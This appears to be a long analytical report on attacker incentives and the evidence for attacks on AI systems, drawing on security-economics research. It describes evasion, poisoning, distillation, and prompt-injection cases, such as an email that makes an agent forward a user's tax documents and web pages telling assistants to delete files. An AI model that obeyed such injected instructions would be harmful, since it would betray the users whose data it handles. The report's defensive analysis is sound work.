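# Should attacks on AI systems be expected? Attacker incentives, AI progress and the evidence

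## What is an attack on an AI system, and why might attacks be expected?

An attack on an AI system is a deliberate attempt to make the system act against the interests of its owner or user, or to steal the system or its data. These systems range from spam filters and face-recognition checks to AI agents, which use tools to do things such as browse, send email, run code or make payments. Intent separates an attack from a malfunction. In *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, a policy paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, Comiter (2019) describes the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, after its software failed to detect a person in the road. An attacker could have caused the same failure by tampering with the car's vision, but nobody did, so the death was an accident.

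Many security researchers expect attacks on AI systems to become common, whoever the attackers are. They reason that the systems are becoming more valuable to attack while attacks are coming to require fewer resources.

### The main kinds of attack

Evasion means changing an input so that a model misjudges it. Several US states used face-recognition checks from the company ID.me to screen people claiming unemployment benefits. In the second half of 2020, ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool those checks. People wore masks, made deepfakes (synthetic video of a face) or used pictures of somebody else, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025).

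In Comiter's main example of evasion, an attacker puts a few pieces of tape in the right places on a stop sign, and a self-driving car's software mistakes the sign for a green light. This works because a model learns visual patterns from a finite set of pictures. Those pictures may show stop signs in sun, in shade and from odd angles, but they cannot show every arrangement of tape, and an attacker can keep trying arrangements until the model misreads the sign.

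Poisoning means corrupting the data a model learns from so that it later behaves as the attacker wants. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to mislead its spam filter about what spam looks like, hoping that later malicious mail would get through. They could try this because the filter kept learning from new mail after its release. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning hard to carry out in the real world because the attacker needs some control over the training, and they list only a few documented cases.

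A rival can copy a model's abilities from outside or steal the model itself. Copying a model's abilities by collecting its answers is called model extraction. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three other AI laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of holding more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to improve their own models. Training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers is called distillation. Companies routinely do this with their own models, but Anthropic complained that these laboratories had broken its terms of service and regional restrictions. Stealing a model is more like ordinary theft. A trained model is a file on a computer, as Comiter points out, and an intruder with an engineer's password can copy it like any other file.

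Prompt injection is text that makes a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, follow an attacker's instructions. The attacker may type it into the chat or, in an indirect injection, hide it in a web page, email or file that the model reads while doing a task for somebody else. A shopkeeper, for example, can put invisible text on a website telling AI assistants to recommend the shop over its rivals. Vassilev and colleagues trace the weakness to language models taking in instructions and data through the same channel. A language model summarising a letter might therefore carry out instructions written in it, whereas a word processor that opens the letter would not.

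When the model runs an agent, injection can become hijacking, in which the agent carries out the attacker's task instead of the user's, or alongside it. In an example from OpenAI, reported in eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Hardens ChatGPT Atlas Against Prompt Injection Attacks*, an attacker's email tricks the agent into forwarding the user's tax documents to the attacker. A chatbot without access to the mailbox could at most have written something misleading.

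Attackers can also hijack an agent without manipulating its model. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes malicious add-ons for OpenClaw, an AI agent with extensive access to the computer it runs on. The add-ons looked like ordinary "skills" but contained hidden code to run the attacker's commands.

### Attacks that use AI

Criminals also use AI as a tool against other targets, which Google Threat Intelligence Group classifies separately from attacks on AI systems. In one case it classifies as tool use, criminals found a previously unknown flaw in a popular server-administration program, apparently with a model's help, and planned to exploit it on a large scale. This was not an attack on an AI system, because the victims would have been people running ordinary software. Such uses affect the security of AI systems only when they make those systems easier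 to attack.

### Predicting attacks without knowing the attackers

Google's analysts could warn the maker of that program because they had the criminals' code. Most people who forecast attacks on AI systems have no such evidence and rely on a structural argument, which is a prediction based on general features of a situation, such as incentives and costs, rather than on knowledge of a particular attacker's plans. For example, someone who knows no thieves can still predict that unlocked bicycles outside a railway station will be stolen, because bicycles can be sold, taking one is quick and plenty of people walk past.

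The main attraction of this sort of prediction is that it does not depend on knowing who the attackers are. But it includes no date or rate, so anyone who holds it can explain away a year with few attacks by saying that attackers have not started yet. To be testable, it has to specify something that people can count.

Attacks can be counted by attempts, by successes (the system did what the attacker wanted) or by harm (someone suffered a loss). ID.me's figure of 80,000 is a count of attempts, and it doesn't show how many people got through or what they took. According to US federal prosecutors, one man who did get through used wigs and fake driver's licences in a $2.5 million unemployment fraud that came to light in 2022. The attack on Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016, clearly succeeded but did little harm. Users poisoned the chatbot in less than a day and Microsoft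 took it down, but the loss was mostly embarrassment. In 2026, Google found web pages with text meant to make AI assistants delete every file on the user's machine, though the company thought this was unlikely to succeed.

### The argument in five premises

Spelled out, the case for expecting attacks needs five premises:

1. AI systems give access to things of value.
2. They have weaknesses that persist.
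3. Attacking them is getting cheaper.
4. Some capable actors are willing to attack them, and nothing deters those actors.
5. No easier route to the same gain exists.

The claim about value is easiest to see with agents. OpenAI wrote in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that its browser agent becomes "a higher-value target" as it helps people get more done, since it works with the same data and context as the user. The value to an attacker can also be non-financial. Comiter saw strong incentives to attack the filters that remove extremist material from social networks, because groups such as ISIS had used those networks to recruit and would want to keep doing so.

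AI differs most from other software in how persistent its weaknesses are. A conventional flaw is usually a mistake in the code, which the maker can correct. Comiter argued that the weaknesses of machine learning lie in the method itself, so that even a model built to exacting standards from clean data remains open to attack. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023), a report on a workshop of security, legal and government specialists, is more cautious, saying that a repair may require expensive retraining, may make the model worse at its normal work, or may not be feasible. Companies that sell language models now write in similar terms. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says that indirect prompt injection is not a problem one solves and moves on from, and TechRadar's *OpenAI says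 it's had to protect its Atlas AI browser* quotes OpenAI as calling prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Defence may still help. A company can block every injection it has seen and remain open to the next one, but the next one may be expensive to find, and OpenAI says that raising this expense is an aim of its defence.

Comiter expected attacks on AI to become easy enough for amateurs, as deepfakes had. The deepfake technique came from advanced research, but amateurs were soon making fake videos because somebody had packaged it in an easy application that ordinary computers could run. He noted that free tools for crafting attacks on AI already existed. The analogy covers the skill an attack takes, but it offers little evidence about how hard the other steps are, such as finding a victim or turning access into money.

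An attack requires an actor who is both willing and able to carry it out. A prankster may lack the ability, and a rival laboratory that has it may be afraid of being sued. Participants in the 2022 workshop behind Musser and colleagues' report suspected that attacks would be most common where defeating a model brings clear financial benefit to private hackers or strategic advantage to a state. Many AI systems offer neither, so the prediction applies to a much narrower set.

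The premise that attackers have no easier route is the one that writers on the subject most often leave unstated, and it is probably the most doubtful. A vandal who wants cars to run a stop sign can pull the sign out of the ground, and a thief who wants somebody's email can send them a fake login page. Musser and colleagues acknowledge that computers already have many easily exploited flaws unrelated to AI. They warn developers not to use those flaws as an excuse for neglecting AI security, which is reasonable advice, but an attacker may still find the flaws easier to exploit than the AI system.

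### What follows if the premises hold

If all five hold, attempts are likely. But a cheaper attack may still cost too much. Attackers who want money also need to meet the profit condition, which requires that their average gain over all attempts, including failures, exceed the average cost.

Enough attempts make at least one success likely, even if each attempt will probably fail. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p at one in a thousand, 1,000 attempts give a 63 per cent chance of at least one success and 5,000 give more than 99 per cent. The formula can overstate an attacker's chances, because real attempts may not be independent. A thousand copies of one injection, sent to one well-defended model, may all fail for the same reason, so sending more copies may add little to the chance of success.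 The formula is more accurate for attackers who vary their methods.

The five premises imply serious harm only with a further premise, that some successful attacks cause large losses and the owner cannot stop or reverse those attacks in time. Comiter judged AI still suitable for filtering extremist posts, despite its vulnerability, partly because a successful attack would at worst make the filter useless, leaving the network no worse off than if it had never installed one. If attacks succeeded as often against an agent that makes payments, its owner could lose money and end up worse off than without the agent.

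The premises also do different work, as becomes clear when one removes them singly and keeps the rest.

| Premise removed | Attempts on AI systems | Successes | Serious harm through AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to things of value | Pranks and experiments only | Possible | Unlikely |
| Persistent weaknesses | Likely until attackers learn that they fail | Few and short-lived | Unlikely |
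| Falling cost | Likely where attacks already pay, with no reason to expect growth | Likely in the same places | Possible, mainly at rich targets |
| Willing, undeterred actors | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| No easier route | Few | Few | Unlikely, though the owner may suffer the same loss another way |

The prediction that attacks will spread from banks and ministries to ordinary users depends on falling costs, but the prediction that attacks will happen does not, provided some are affordable today. If attackers have an easier route than the AI system, the prediction that they will attack AI systems in particular fails. The system's owner still has little cause for relief, because a thief can get the same email with a fake login page.

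### How the argument developed

An early version of the argument for expecting attacks appears in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), which grew out of a February 2017 workshop in Oxford and looked about five years ahead. Most of the paper concerns people using AI to do harm, but it also covers attackers who compromise an AI system to undermine somebody's security. It predicts that attacks exploiting the weaknesses of AI systems will become more typical, and says this "follows directly" from the weaknesses being unresolved and the systems probably becoming pervasive. Strictly, those two conditions are not enough, because attackers would have little reason beyond mischief to target systems with nothing worth taking.

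Elsewhere in the report, Brundage and colleagues argued that AI can do work that attackers otherwise pay people to do, and can repeat it at little extra cost, so more targets become worth attacking. They added that automation gives attackers anonymity and distance from the victim, which may make more people willing to attack. However, they made these points about attacks in general, and their whole forecast applied only in the absence of adequate defences.

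Comiter, a year later, wrote only about attacks on AI systems and focused mostly on persistence and cost. He opens with a terrorist who needs only tape and walking shoes, and remarks on the return from "a $1.50 investment in tape". This is a weak economic argument because it leaves out the work of finding an arrangement of tape that fools the cars on a particular road. He answered the objection that such attacks demand too much expertise to be practical by citing deepfakes as a precedent, but he said much less about why an attacker with a choice of methods would pick this one. When Musser and colleagues wrote in 2023, attacks on deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind most modern AI, had still mostly occurred in research settings, although people had been trying to evade spam filters and manipulate recommendation systems for decades.

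In an April 2026 blog post about prompt injection on the web, Google argued that attackers tend to weigh costs against benefits. In the past, they regarded indirect injection as exotic and difficult, and a compromised AI system often could not carry out the malicious action reliably. Google believed this could soon change, because more capable systems are more valuable targets and attackers have begun automating their operations with AI agents, which lowers the cost of an attack. It therefore expected attempts to grow in scale and sophistication.

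This version improves on the earlier ones by explaining the quiet years as well as the predicted growth. On this account, attacks were rare because they took too many resources and yielded too little. Its conclusion predicts attempts, not successes or losses. But it does not compare these attacks with other ways of getting the same thing, and a month later the company's own threat analysts gave a reason to make that comparison. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers had not found a breakthrough method of getting past the core security of the most advanced models, and were instead getting into AI systems through the surrounding software, using methods long familiar from other supply chains. In the best-documented case, a criminal group called TeamPCP planted credential-stealing code in several widely used software projects, including LiteLLM, a utility that connects programs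 to AI models from different companies. The group made money from the stolen credentials through partnerships with ransomware and extortion gangs.

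## When does an attack pay?

An attacker without partners like TeamPCP's can break into a system and still earn nothing. Microsoft researchers Cormac Herley and Dinei Florêncio worked out much of the economics behind this between 2010 and 2014. They wrote about passwords, spam and bank fraud, but their reasoning depends on costs and gains, so it also applies to AI systems, though the numbers differ.

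### The attacker who tries everything

A threat model sets out what a defender assumes an attacker wants, knows and can do. The traditional model has one defender, Alice, and one attacker, Mallory, who tries each attack on a list until one succeeds or none remain. If Mallory is motivated enough, Alice is safe only when she has blocked every attack on the list.

The traditional model describes some defenders well, such as a ministry that a foreign intelligence service is determined to get into. Herley (2014), in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, argued that it cannot describe everyone. About two billion people were using the internet when he wrote. Even two million attackers, about a third of the number of software developers in the world, would each have 1,000 users to attack, too many to pursue with that determination. The model also predicts far more harm than people suffer. Florêncio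 and Herley (2013), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, cited a survey in which 90 per cent of people used the same password for several accounts, while estimates put the share of users who had an account hijacked in any year below 5 per cent.

Attackers are outnumbered, but they can use software that attacks a million people automatically. To explain why so many weak defences survive, we also need to know how much attacks cost and earn.

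### The profit condition

To write the profit condition as a formula, suppose an attacker makes N attempts at a total cost of C(N), and a fraction p of them bring in an average of g dollars each. The total gain is N × p × g. Dividing by N gives an average gain per attempt of p × g, which Herley writes as E{G} (the expected gain), and an average cost of C = C(N)/N. The attack pays if

E{G} − C > 0

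If one attempt in 1,000 brings in $500, the average attempt brings in 50 cents. An attack that costs 40 cents per attempt therefore makes money, and one that costs 60 cents loses money. Someone who heard only about the successful attempt in the second attack would see a $500 return on 60 cents.

The cost of an attack includes finding victims, breaking in and turning access into money. Herley argued that these costs matter, because if attacks were free, criminals would attack every target continuously and spam would overwhelm all other internet traffic. He was responding to the view, held by many people, that the costs are negligible because a script can run all night for almost nothing. He also doubted that a script that finds dozens of victims today will keep finding dozens more each day.

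Some direct evidence suggests that cost holds attackers back. In *Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk*, Allodi (2018) describes joining a Russian criminal market that sold exploits, which are pieces of code that take advantage of a flaw in software. The 38 packages cost between $100 and $8,000. Allodi compared the exploits for sale with the security company Symantec's records of which flaws criminals were attacking on a large scale. Each doubling in an exploit's price was associated with roughly half the odds of finding it in large-scale use. This correlation comes from one market, and older exploits were cheaper, so age may explain part of it. The result still fits the profit condition better than the assumption that Mallory uses whatever works.

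People get away with bad passwords because an attacker's gains are averaged over many failed attempts. In an example from Florêncio and Herley, 1 per cent of a bank's customers use their dog's name as a password, and a script can find the dog's name online for 1 per cent of customers and the bank username for 1 per cent. If these three things are independent, the script opens one account in a million. With $100 in each account, the average gain is a hundredth of a cent per customer. Other people will also think of such a simple method. If 100 attackers run the same script, they all get into the same accounts and split the money, which leaves each of them an average of a ten-thousandth of a cent per customer.

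The customer with the careless password is safe here because most other customers chose something else. Users of an AI assistant may not have that protection. They all rely on the same model, so an injection that works against one user's assistant may work against most others.

### Attacks that scale and attacks that do not

An attack is scalable if doubling the number of targets much less than doubles its total cost. Herley writes this as C(2N) ≪ 2·C(N), where C(N) is the cost of attacking N targets. Phishing emails, which imitate a bank or another trusted sender to collect passwords, are an example. With a non-scalable attack, attacking 2,000 targets costs about twice as much as attacking 1,000.

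*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) compares a spam campaign with an attacker who works on each victim by hand. The campaign sent 350 million emails and brought in $2,800. If it only broke even, it also cost $2,800, enough to pay someone on the US minimum wage to spend an hour on each of 386 people. To match the spammer's income, the manual attacker has to earn about 900,000 times as much per target.

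A higher success rate can't close that gap when the victims are equally rich. In an experiment that Herley cites, 16 per cent of people fell for a generic phishing email and 72 per cent fell for a personalised one, only 4.5 times as many. Manual attackers therefore need victims worth far more than average. Value must be concentrated in a few people or companies and visible from outside, since an attacker who cannot tell who is rich can only pick at random.

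Personalising the spam would not have helped the spammer much either. The campaign earned less than a thousandth of a cent per email, so even a 4.5-fold improvement would have justified spending only about three thousandths of a cent to tailor each one, and only software could do the work at that price.

Most types of attack do not scale, because a single step that takes a person's time for each target is enough to prevent it. Watching someone type a password requires the attacker to be nearby. Guessing a password from the name of somebody's favourite team requires research on that person. The "stuck in London" scam, a common way to make money from stolen social-network accounts, also takes a lot of labour for each victim. Internet users still see scalable attacks every day, because the few types that do scale reach everybody. According to Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*,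 Herley told a 2010 workshop that when rewards grow faster than costs, "you attack everyone as often as possible".

Scale has drawbacks for the attacker too. A message that reaches millions of people also reaches security companies, who start to block it, and other criminals, who copy it.

Part of an attack on an AI system can scale even when the whole attack does not. Hiding instructions on a public web page takes the attacker no more work if 10,000 AI assistants read the page than if ten do. But if the attacker then has to read through each stolen mailbox to find something to sell, the work grows with the number of mailboxes.

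### Finding targets worth attacking

An attacker who cannot afford to attack everybody has to choose targets. Herley calls a target viable if the attack would succeed and the attacker could make more from the access than the attack costs. It is hard to tell in advance which targets are viable, and the attacker loses money on every attack against one that is not.

Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, worked out when attackers need to choose their targets. If a failed attack loses C and a successful one makes a net gain of G, attacking everybody is profitable only when the viable share of the population is greater than C/(G + C). If 1 per cent of targets are viable, there are 99 failures for each success, so the net gain from a success has to be more than 99 times the cost of a failure.

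When viable targets are rarer than that, the attacker has to look for signs of viability, such as an occupation or an address. Suppose 1 target in 10,000 is viable and 1 attack in 20 must succeed for the attacker to profit. A population of one million then contains 100 viable targets and 999,900 others. Even if all 100 viable targets show the sign, the attacker can attack at most 1,900 of the others and still profit, because 100 successes in 2,000 attacks is 1 in 20. The sign can therefore appear in no more than 0.19 per cent of the others, so it must be at least 526 times as common among viable targets as among the rest.

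Bayes' theorem gives the same answer for any population. The odds after seeing a sign equal the odds before, multiplied by how many times as common the sign is among viable targets as among other targets. The odds start at 1 to 9,999 and have to reach 1 to 19, so the sign must be about 526 times as common among viable targets (9,999 divided by 19). Herley gives 500, using an approximation that is close enough here.

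Few signs are that informative. According to figures Herley cites, a mammogram is about 14.5 times as likely to be positive for a woman who has breast cancer as for one who does not, and medicine has had decades of data to work with. If 1 target in 10,000 is viable, an attacker with an equally good sign would succeed about once in 690 attempts.

Signs that a target is viable also become less useful as viable targets become rarer. Suppose that 1 target in 100 is viable, and that a target with a particular sign is 90 per cent likely to be viable. The sign must be 891 times as common among viable targets as among the rest, since it turns odds of 1 to 99 into odds of 9 to 1. If only 1 target in 100,000 is viable, the same sign gives odds of 891 to 99,999, so the probability falls from 90 per cent to about 0.9 per cent. Herley's article gives 0.09 per cent, about ten times too low, because his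 approximation fails when a probability is as high as 90 per cent.

A fall in the number of viable targets therefore leaves the attacker with fewer to find and makes a smaller share of them worth pursuing. In one of the examples in Herley's paper on scammers, a success gains nine times what a failure costs, and the attacker can rank a viable target above a non-viable one 90 per cent of the time. When the viable share falls from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, the number of people the attacker can profitably victimise falls by a factor of almost 24.

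Attackers could do better if they learned which signs mark a likely victim, but they need many past victims to learn the signs, and they can't find many victims until they know them. They may also run out of money first. Suppose each attempt costs $20, one in 1,000 succeeds, and a success brings in $30,000. The average profit is $10 per attempt, but an attacker who starts with $10,000 can pay for only 500 attempts and has about a 61 per cent chance of spending it all before the first success. After 500 failures, the attacker has no good way to tell whether the attack is unprofitable or they were unlucky.

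Attackers can waste less effort by getting the most promising victims to identify themselves. Scammers who promise a share of an African fortune can send the first email for almost nothing, but each reply leads to a long correspondence, so they don't want replies from people who will eventually see through the story. Herley suggests that this is why 51 per cent of the scam emails in one online collection mention Nigeria. Many people already associate the country with fraud, so anyone who still replies is unusually likely to pay. He reached this explanation by analysing the costs, not by asking scammers, so it shows that mentioning Nigeria makes economic sense, but not that anyone planned it.

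### Access is not money

An attacker may gain nothing even from a well-chosen victim, because the attacker also needs a way to get money out and keep it, which this report calls monetisation. Florêncio and Herley (2011) studied monetisation for US bank accounts in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* Federal rules limit a customer's loss from an unauthorised electronic transfer to $50 if the customer reports it promptly, and many banks refund everything.

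Florêncio and Herley concluded from this guarantee that banks must be able to reverse transfers that require only a password. If thieves could easily make online transfers that nobody could trace or reverse, so could customers. A dishonest customer could send $10,000 to a secret second account, report a theft and collect another $10,000 from the bank. Banks would not survive this kind of fraud. For payments that they can't reverse, they require more than a password, such as a signature and identification in person.

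Thieves get round this with money mules, people who receive stolen money in their own accounts and pass it on. Many mules believe they have found a legitimate job working from home. The bank can reverse the thief's transfer to the mule, but it can't reverse the payment the mule then sends through a service such as Western Union. The table shows a theft of $9,000 in which the mule keeps 10 per cent.

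| | Before the bank discovers the theft | After the bank reverses the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Account holder | −$9,000 | $0 |
| Money mule | +$900 | −$8,100 |
| Thief | +$8,100 | +$8,100 |

The thief has in effect stolen from the mule. If the mule cannot repay the $8,100, a bank takes the loss.

A thief can use each mule only once or twice, so the supply of mules limits how much thieves can take. Florêncio and Herley cite a 2010 Cisco estimate that there could be as many as 10,000 stolen credentials for every one the available mules could handle. This would explain why sellers offered bank passwords for a few cents or less per dollar in the account. But Florêncio and Herley admit that these prices are weak evidence, because researchers had seen offers but no completed sales.

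Phishers' choice of targets supports the same view. *Phishing and Money Mules* (Florêncio and Herley, 2010) reports that 40 per cent of phishing sites in 2007 imitated PayPal, a service for sending money to strangers. The four largest US investment firms together managed more than $4.6 trillion but attracted less than 1 per cent of phishing attacks. Fidelity, one of the four, protected its customers with only a username and password, while PayPal also offered a security device. Phishers most likely preferred PayPal because money was easier to get out of it.

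Reversals also sometimes succeed in practice. Florêncio and Herley list five thefts from small organisations, reported by the journalist Brian Krebs, in which thieves took about $5 million in total and banks blocked or recovered about $4 million. Five publicised cases are not a representative sample, but they show that thieves can keep much less than they steal.

If money mules are the bottleneck, stealing twice as many passwords does not double the thieves' income, and preventing a few password thefts does not reduce fraud. The same could happen with AI systems. An attacker who finds a cheaper way to hijack email assistants will gain access to more mailboxes, but will earn more only if there was already a way to make money from a mailbox.

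Florêncio and Herley limited these conclusions to US consumers' bank accounts, and criminals have since found other ways to get paid. Extortion avoids reversals because the victim sends the money deliberately. In 2014 Herley mentioned ransomware only briefly, as a strategy that worked best against people without good backups. Stolen credentials can now be worth a good deal to someone who has no mules, as TeamPCP's partners show.

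### Attackers who do not want cash

The profit condition applies to people who attack for money. Florêncio and Herley say that their model leaves out attackers who know their victim, act from revenge or curiosity, or want to be famous. It also leaves out advanced persistent threats, the long and well-funded intrusions that people usually associate with states.

These attackers also have budgets, but they weigh the cost against something that has no market price. A spy who wants one minister's correspondence gains nothing from attacking a million other people, and can spend months on a single mailbox. For that minister, the traditional threat model is about right, and one weak defence may be enough to let the spy in. Allodi likewise restricts his results to untargeted attacks, and doubts that it makes sense to assign probabilities to targeted ones.

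Attackers who don't need money can also skip monetisation, which is often the hardest step for thieves. A saboteur only has to stop the system from working, and a prankster only has to get a screenshot. The laboratories that Anthropic accused of copying Claude didn't need money mules, because they could train their own models directly on Claude's answers.

These attackers can gain little and still cause their victims large losses. Hackers spent several hours taking over the Twitter and iTunes accounts of Mat Honan, a journalist at *Wired*, and wiped several of his devices, destroying his data. Honan considered himself lucky that they hadn't gone on to his bank account, but Herley thought this was "almost certainly wrong", because what they had achieved would have been very hard to turn into money. People may still carry out an attack that fails the profit condition, and it may do a lot of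 damage.

A forecast about thieves can therefore rely on prices and success rates. To predict attacks by states and saboteurs, a forecaster has to know what they want and how badly they want it. The structural argument was supposed to make that kind of knowledge unnecessary.

### What an AI system could change

AI could change four quantities in the profit condition: the value an attack reaches, its chance of success, the cost of working on each target and the cost of finding targets. Suppose an attacker succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and keeps $500 each time. Each attempt costs $1, with 60 cents spent working on the target and 40 cents spent finding it. The attacker loses an average of 50 cents per attempt. The table changes one quantity at a time.

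| Change | Average gain | Average cost | Profit per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.50 | $1.00 | −$0.50 |
| Value kept rises from $500 to $1,500 | $1.50 | $1.00 | +$0.50 |
| Success rises from 1 to 3 in 1,000 | $1.50 | $1.00 | +$0.50 |
| Attack cost falls from 60 to 6 cents | $0.50 | $0.46 | +$0.04 |
| Finding cost falls from 40 to 4 cents | $0.50 | $0.64 | −$0.14 |

The numbers are invented, but they show that an attack can still lose money after one of the two costs falls sharply. If both costs fell to a tenth, the attacker would make 40 cents per attempt.

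The value in the table is money that the attacker keeps, so hijacking an agent that makes payments is worth less if a bank can reverse them.

Herley's observation that users vastly outnumber attackers depends on attackers being people. If software could do the research and correspondence that now take a person's time, some non-scalable attacks would become scalable. An attacker also has to recover the cost of developing an attack from all the victims together. *Failure got cheap*, a blog post by lucavauda, summarises a 2025 paper by Carlini and colleagues, which argues that thousands of niche programs with few users become worth attacking if language models make it much cheaper to find a flaw and write an exploit.

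Attackers may not need to find targets for some attacks on AI agents. An attacker can leave instructions on a web page and wait for agents to read them, much as a scammer waits for replies. The attacker still needs some of those agents to have access to something worth taking.

AI could vary automated attacks so that they no longer all fail together. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2026) shows that defenders can respond by adding layers of defence. If an attempt has to get past n independent defences and each defence fails with probability p, the attempt succeeds with probability pⁿ. With ten defences that each fail 43 per cent of the time, about one attempt in 4,600 gets through. With 20, about one in 21 million does.

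This calculation assumes that attackers learn nothing from failure. Lohn also considers attackers who, once they have beaten a defence, can beat it every time. They would need only about 13 failed attempts, on average, to get through the same ten defences. Defenders then have to notice the attacker during those failures. In one of Lohn's examples, each of 15 defences takes an average of 20 attempts to beat, and the defender has a 5 per cent chance of spotting each attempt. The chance that any of 100,000 attackers gets through unnoticed is then below 5 per cent. But an attacker who has a private copy of the same model can make as many failed attempts on it as necessary without the defender noticing.

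## Why do attackers leave most known weaknesses alone?

Attackers ignore almost all known flaws in ordinary software. By one count, mass attacks on the web used about 100 of the 50,000 vulnerabilities in public databases, or 0.2 per cent. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) took this figure from earlier research and tried to explain it in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*. If the figure is roughly right, a weakness in an AI system is very little evidence that somebody will attack it.

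### The work-averse attacker

Herley's profit condition is a test of whether an attack is worth making. Allodi and colleagues asked when an attacker who already has a working attack should build another, and concluded that the attacker should usually wait. They call this attacker "work-averse" because he keeps using an old method until it is no longer profitable before building a new one.

The delay comes from the way costs and income are spread over time. Writing a reliable exploit takes skilled work, which the attacker pays for once, at the start. Keeping it running afterwards is cheap, since software can disguise the malicious code from antivirus programs in minutes. Income, meanwhile, shrinks as people install patches, the updates that repair a flaw. If an exploit works on a fraction θ of N machines, and owners patch at rate λ, the number of machines still open to it after time t is

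N · θ · e^(−λt)

Suppose 100,000 machines run version 1 of a program, and an attacker has an exploit for that version. A new exploit that works on versions 1 and 2 would add nothing on the first day, because nobody has version 2 yet. Six months later, 90 per cent of owners have updated, so the old exploit reaches 10,000 machines and the new one would add 90,000. An attacker who paid for the new exploit on the first day would have spent the money six months too early.

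Under the model's assumptions, the best moment to introduce a new exploit is

T* = (1/δ) · ln[C/r − (δ/(λ + δ)) · M]

Here C is the cost of building the exploit, r is the revenue from each machine, M is the number of extra machines it would reach, and δ measures how strongly the attacker prefers money now to money later. Attackers wait longer when the exploit is more expensive, and less time when each machine brings in more revenue or the exploit would reach more extra machines. Using the discount rates economists usually assume, Allodi and colleagues expected attackers to wait more than 100 days.

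The model predicts that mass attackers will use only one exploit per software version, because a second would mostly reach machines they can already attack. It also predicts that they will choose flaws that are easy to exploit reliably and be slow to take up new ones. These predictions don't apply to a spy who is targeting one particular ministry and will pay for any exploit that works.

### Testing the model on two million attack records

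Allodi and colleagues tested the predictions on records from the security company Symantec, which covered more than a million computers for up to three years each. They could not observe attackers deciding when to write a new exploit, so they compared pairs of attacks on similar machines, noting the time between the attacks and whether both used the same flaw. The full data set had about 2.3 million observations.

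Attackers kept using the same exploits for years. For about 800 days after an attack, a machine was more likely to face another attack on the same flaw than an attack on a new one. Even when two attacks came 1,000 days apart, the second used the same exploit in about 20 per cent of cases.

Repeats were the most common kind of pair in all four categories of software the researchers examined. The model also predicts that pairs using two different flaws in the same version will be the rarest. This was true for browser plug-ins, but for server software the difference was too small to be clear. The result for Internet Explorer contradicted the prediction, and the researchers traced this to a single pair of flaws in version 7. The exploit code for one was essentially the other's code, rearranged and with renamed variables.

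Without that pair, the results again followed the predicted order. Dropping an awkward result after seeing it is normally suspicious, but here the model itself explains the exception. In the model, attackers avoid a second exploit because it costs too much, and this one cost almost nothing.

The statistical support is weaker than two million records might suggest. The relationships were mostly in the predicted directions, but the most complete of the simpler regressions explained only about 13 per cent of the variation in how many machines were attacked. The records come only from Symantec's customers and don't identify the attackers. Allodi and colleagues also acknowledge that other explanations fit. Few people may have the skill to write exploits, or attackers may struggle to find suppliers for the other components they need. The researchers doubt that a lack of skill fully explains the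 pattern, since several sellers compete in underground markets.

Under all of these explanations, most flaws will go unused, but what would change that depends on the explanation. If attackers want to avoid work, they will switch to a new exploit only when it takes less work than their old one or the old one stops working. If they lack skill, attacks will increase when more people learn the skills or get tools that can do the skilled work for them.

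### Attackers who guess

Machine learning research has also produced many attacks that go unused. Many of them rely on gradients, which measure how a model's output would change if each part of the input changed slightly. An attacker can use gradients to find small changes that flip the model's answer. Computing them exactly requires the model's internal parameters, but an attacker can estimate them by sending the model many inputs.

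In 2020 the consultancy Gartner predicted that by 2022, 30 per cent of cyberattacks would use poisoned training data, stolen models or adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model). *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) found nothing close to that. The AI Incident Database then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures, but a search for "evasion" returned two results and a search for "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

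They then looked for attacks directly in the logs of a commercial system that detects phishing pages by their appearance. In July 2022 the system marked 9,174 pages as uncertain and passed them to human analysts. Two of the researchers reviewed about 4,600 of these to find 100 that might have been built to fool the model. Most of the others were just unfamiliar, for example because a company had a new logo.

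The 100 suspicious pages used simple tricks, and some combined several.

| Trick | Pages out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Restyled company name | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropped image | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several overlapping forms or images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised "log in" text | 6 |
| Masked image | 3 |

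Phishers have used some of these tricks for decades to stop software from reading text in pictures. Anyone with an image editor can blur a logo, even without knowing that a machine-learning model will process it.

However, the sample contains only pages that the detector could not classify with confidence. A page that it confidently classified as legitimate would not have reached the analysts, so this method is most likely to miss the best attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues also did not claim to be certain how the pages were made, because analysts can seldom tell that from a finished page. When they presented the work in 2023, their last slide on whether real attackers compute gradients read "We cannot prove it (yet)".

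Evidence since then has not overturned their view, at least for software that watches networks for intruders. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that nobody has concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients, and says the practical attack is to make simple changes blindly. But it relies on earlier work by Apruzzese and others for this, so it adds little independent evidence.

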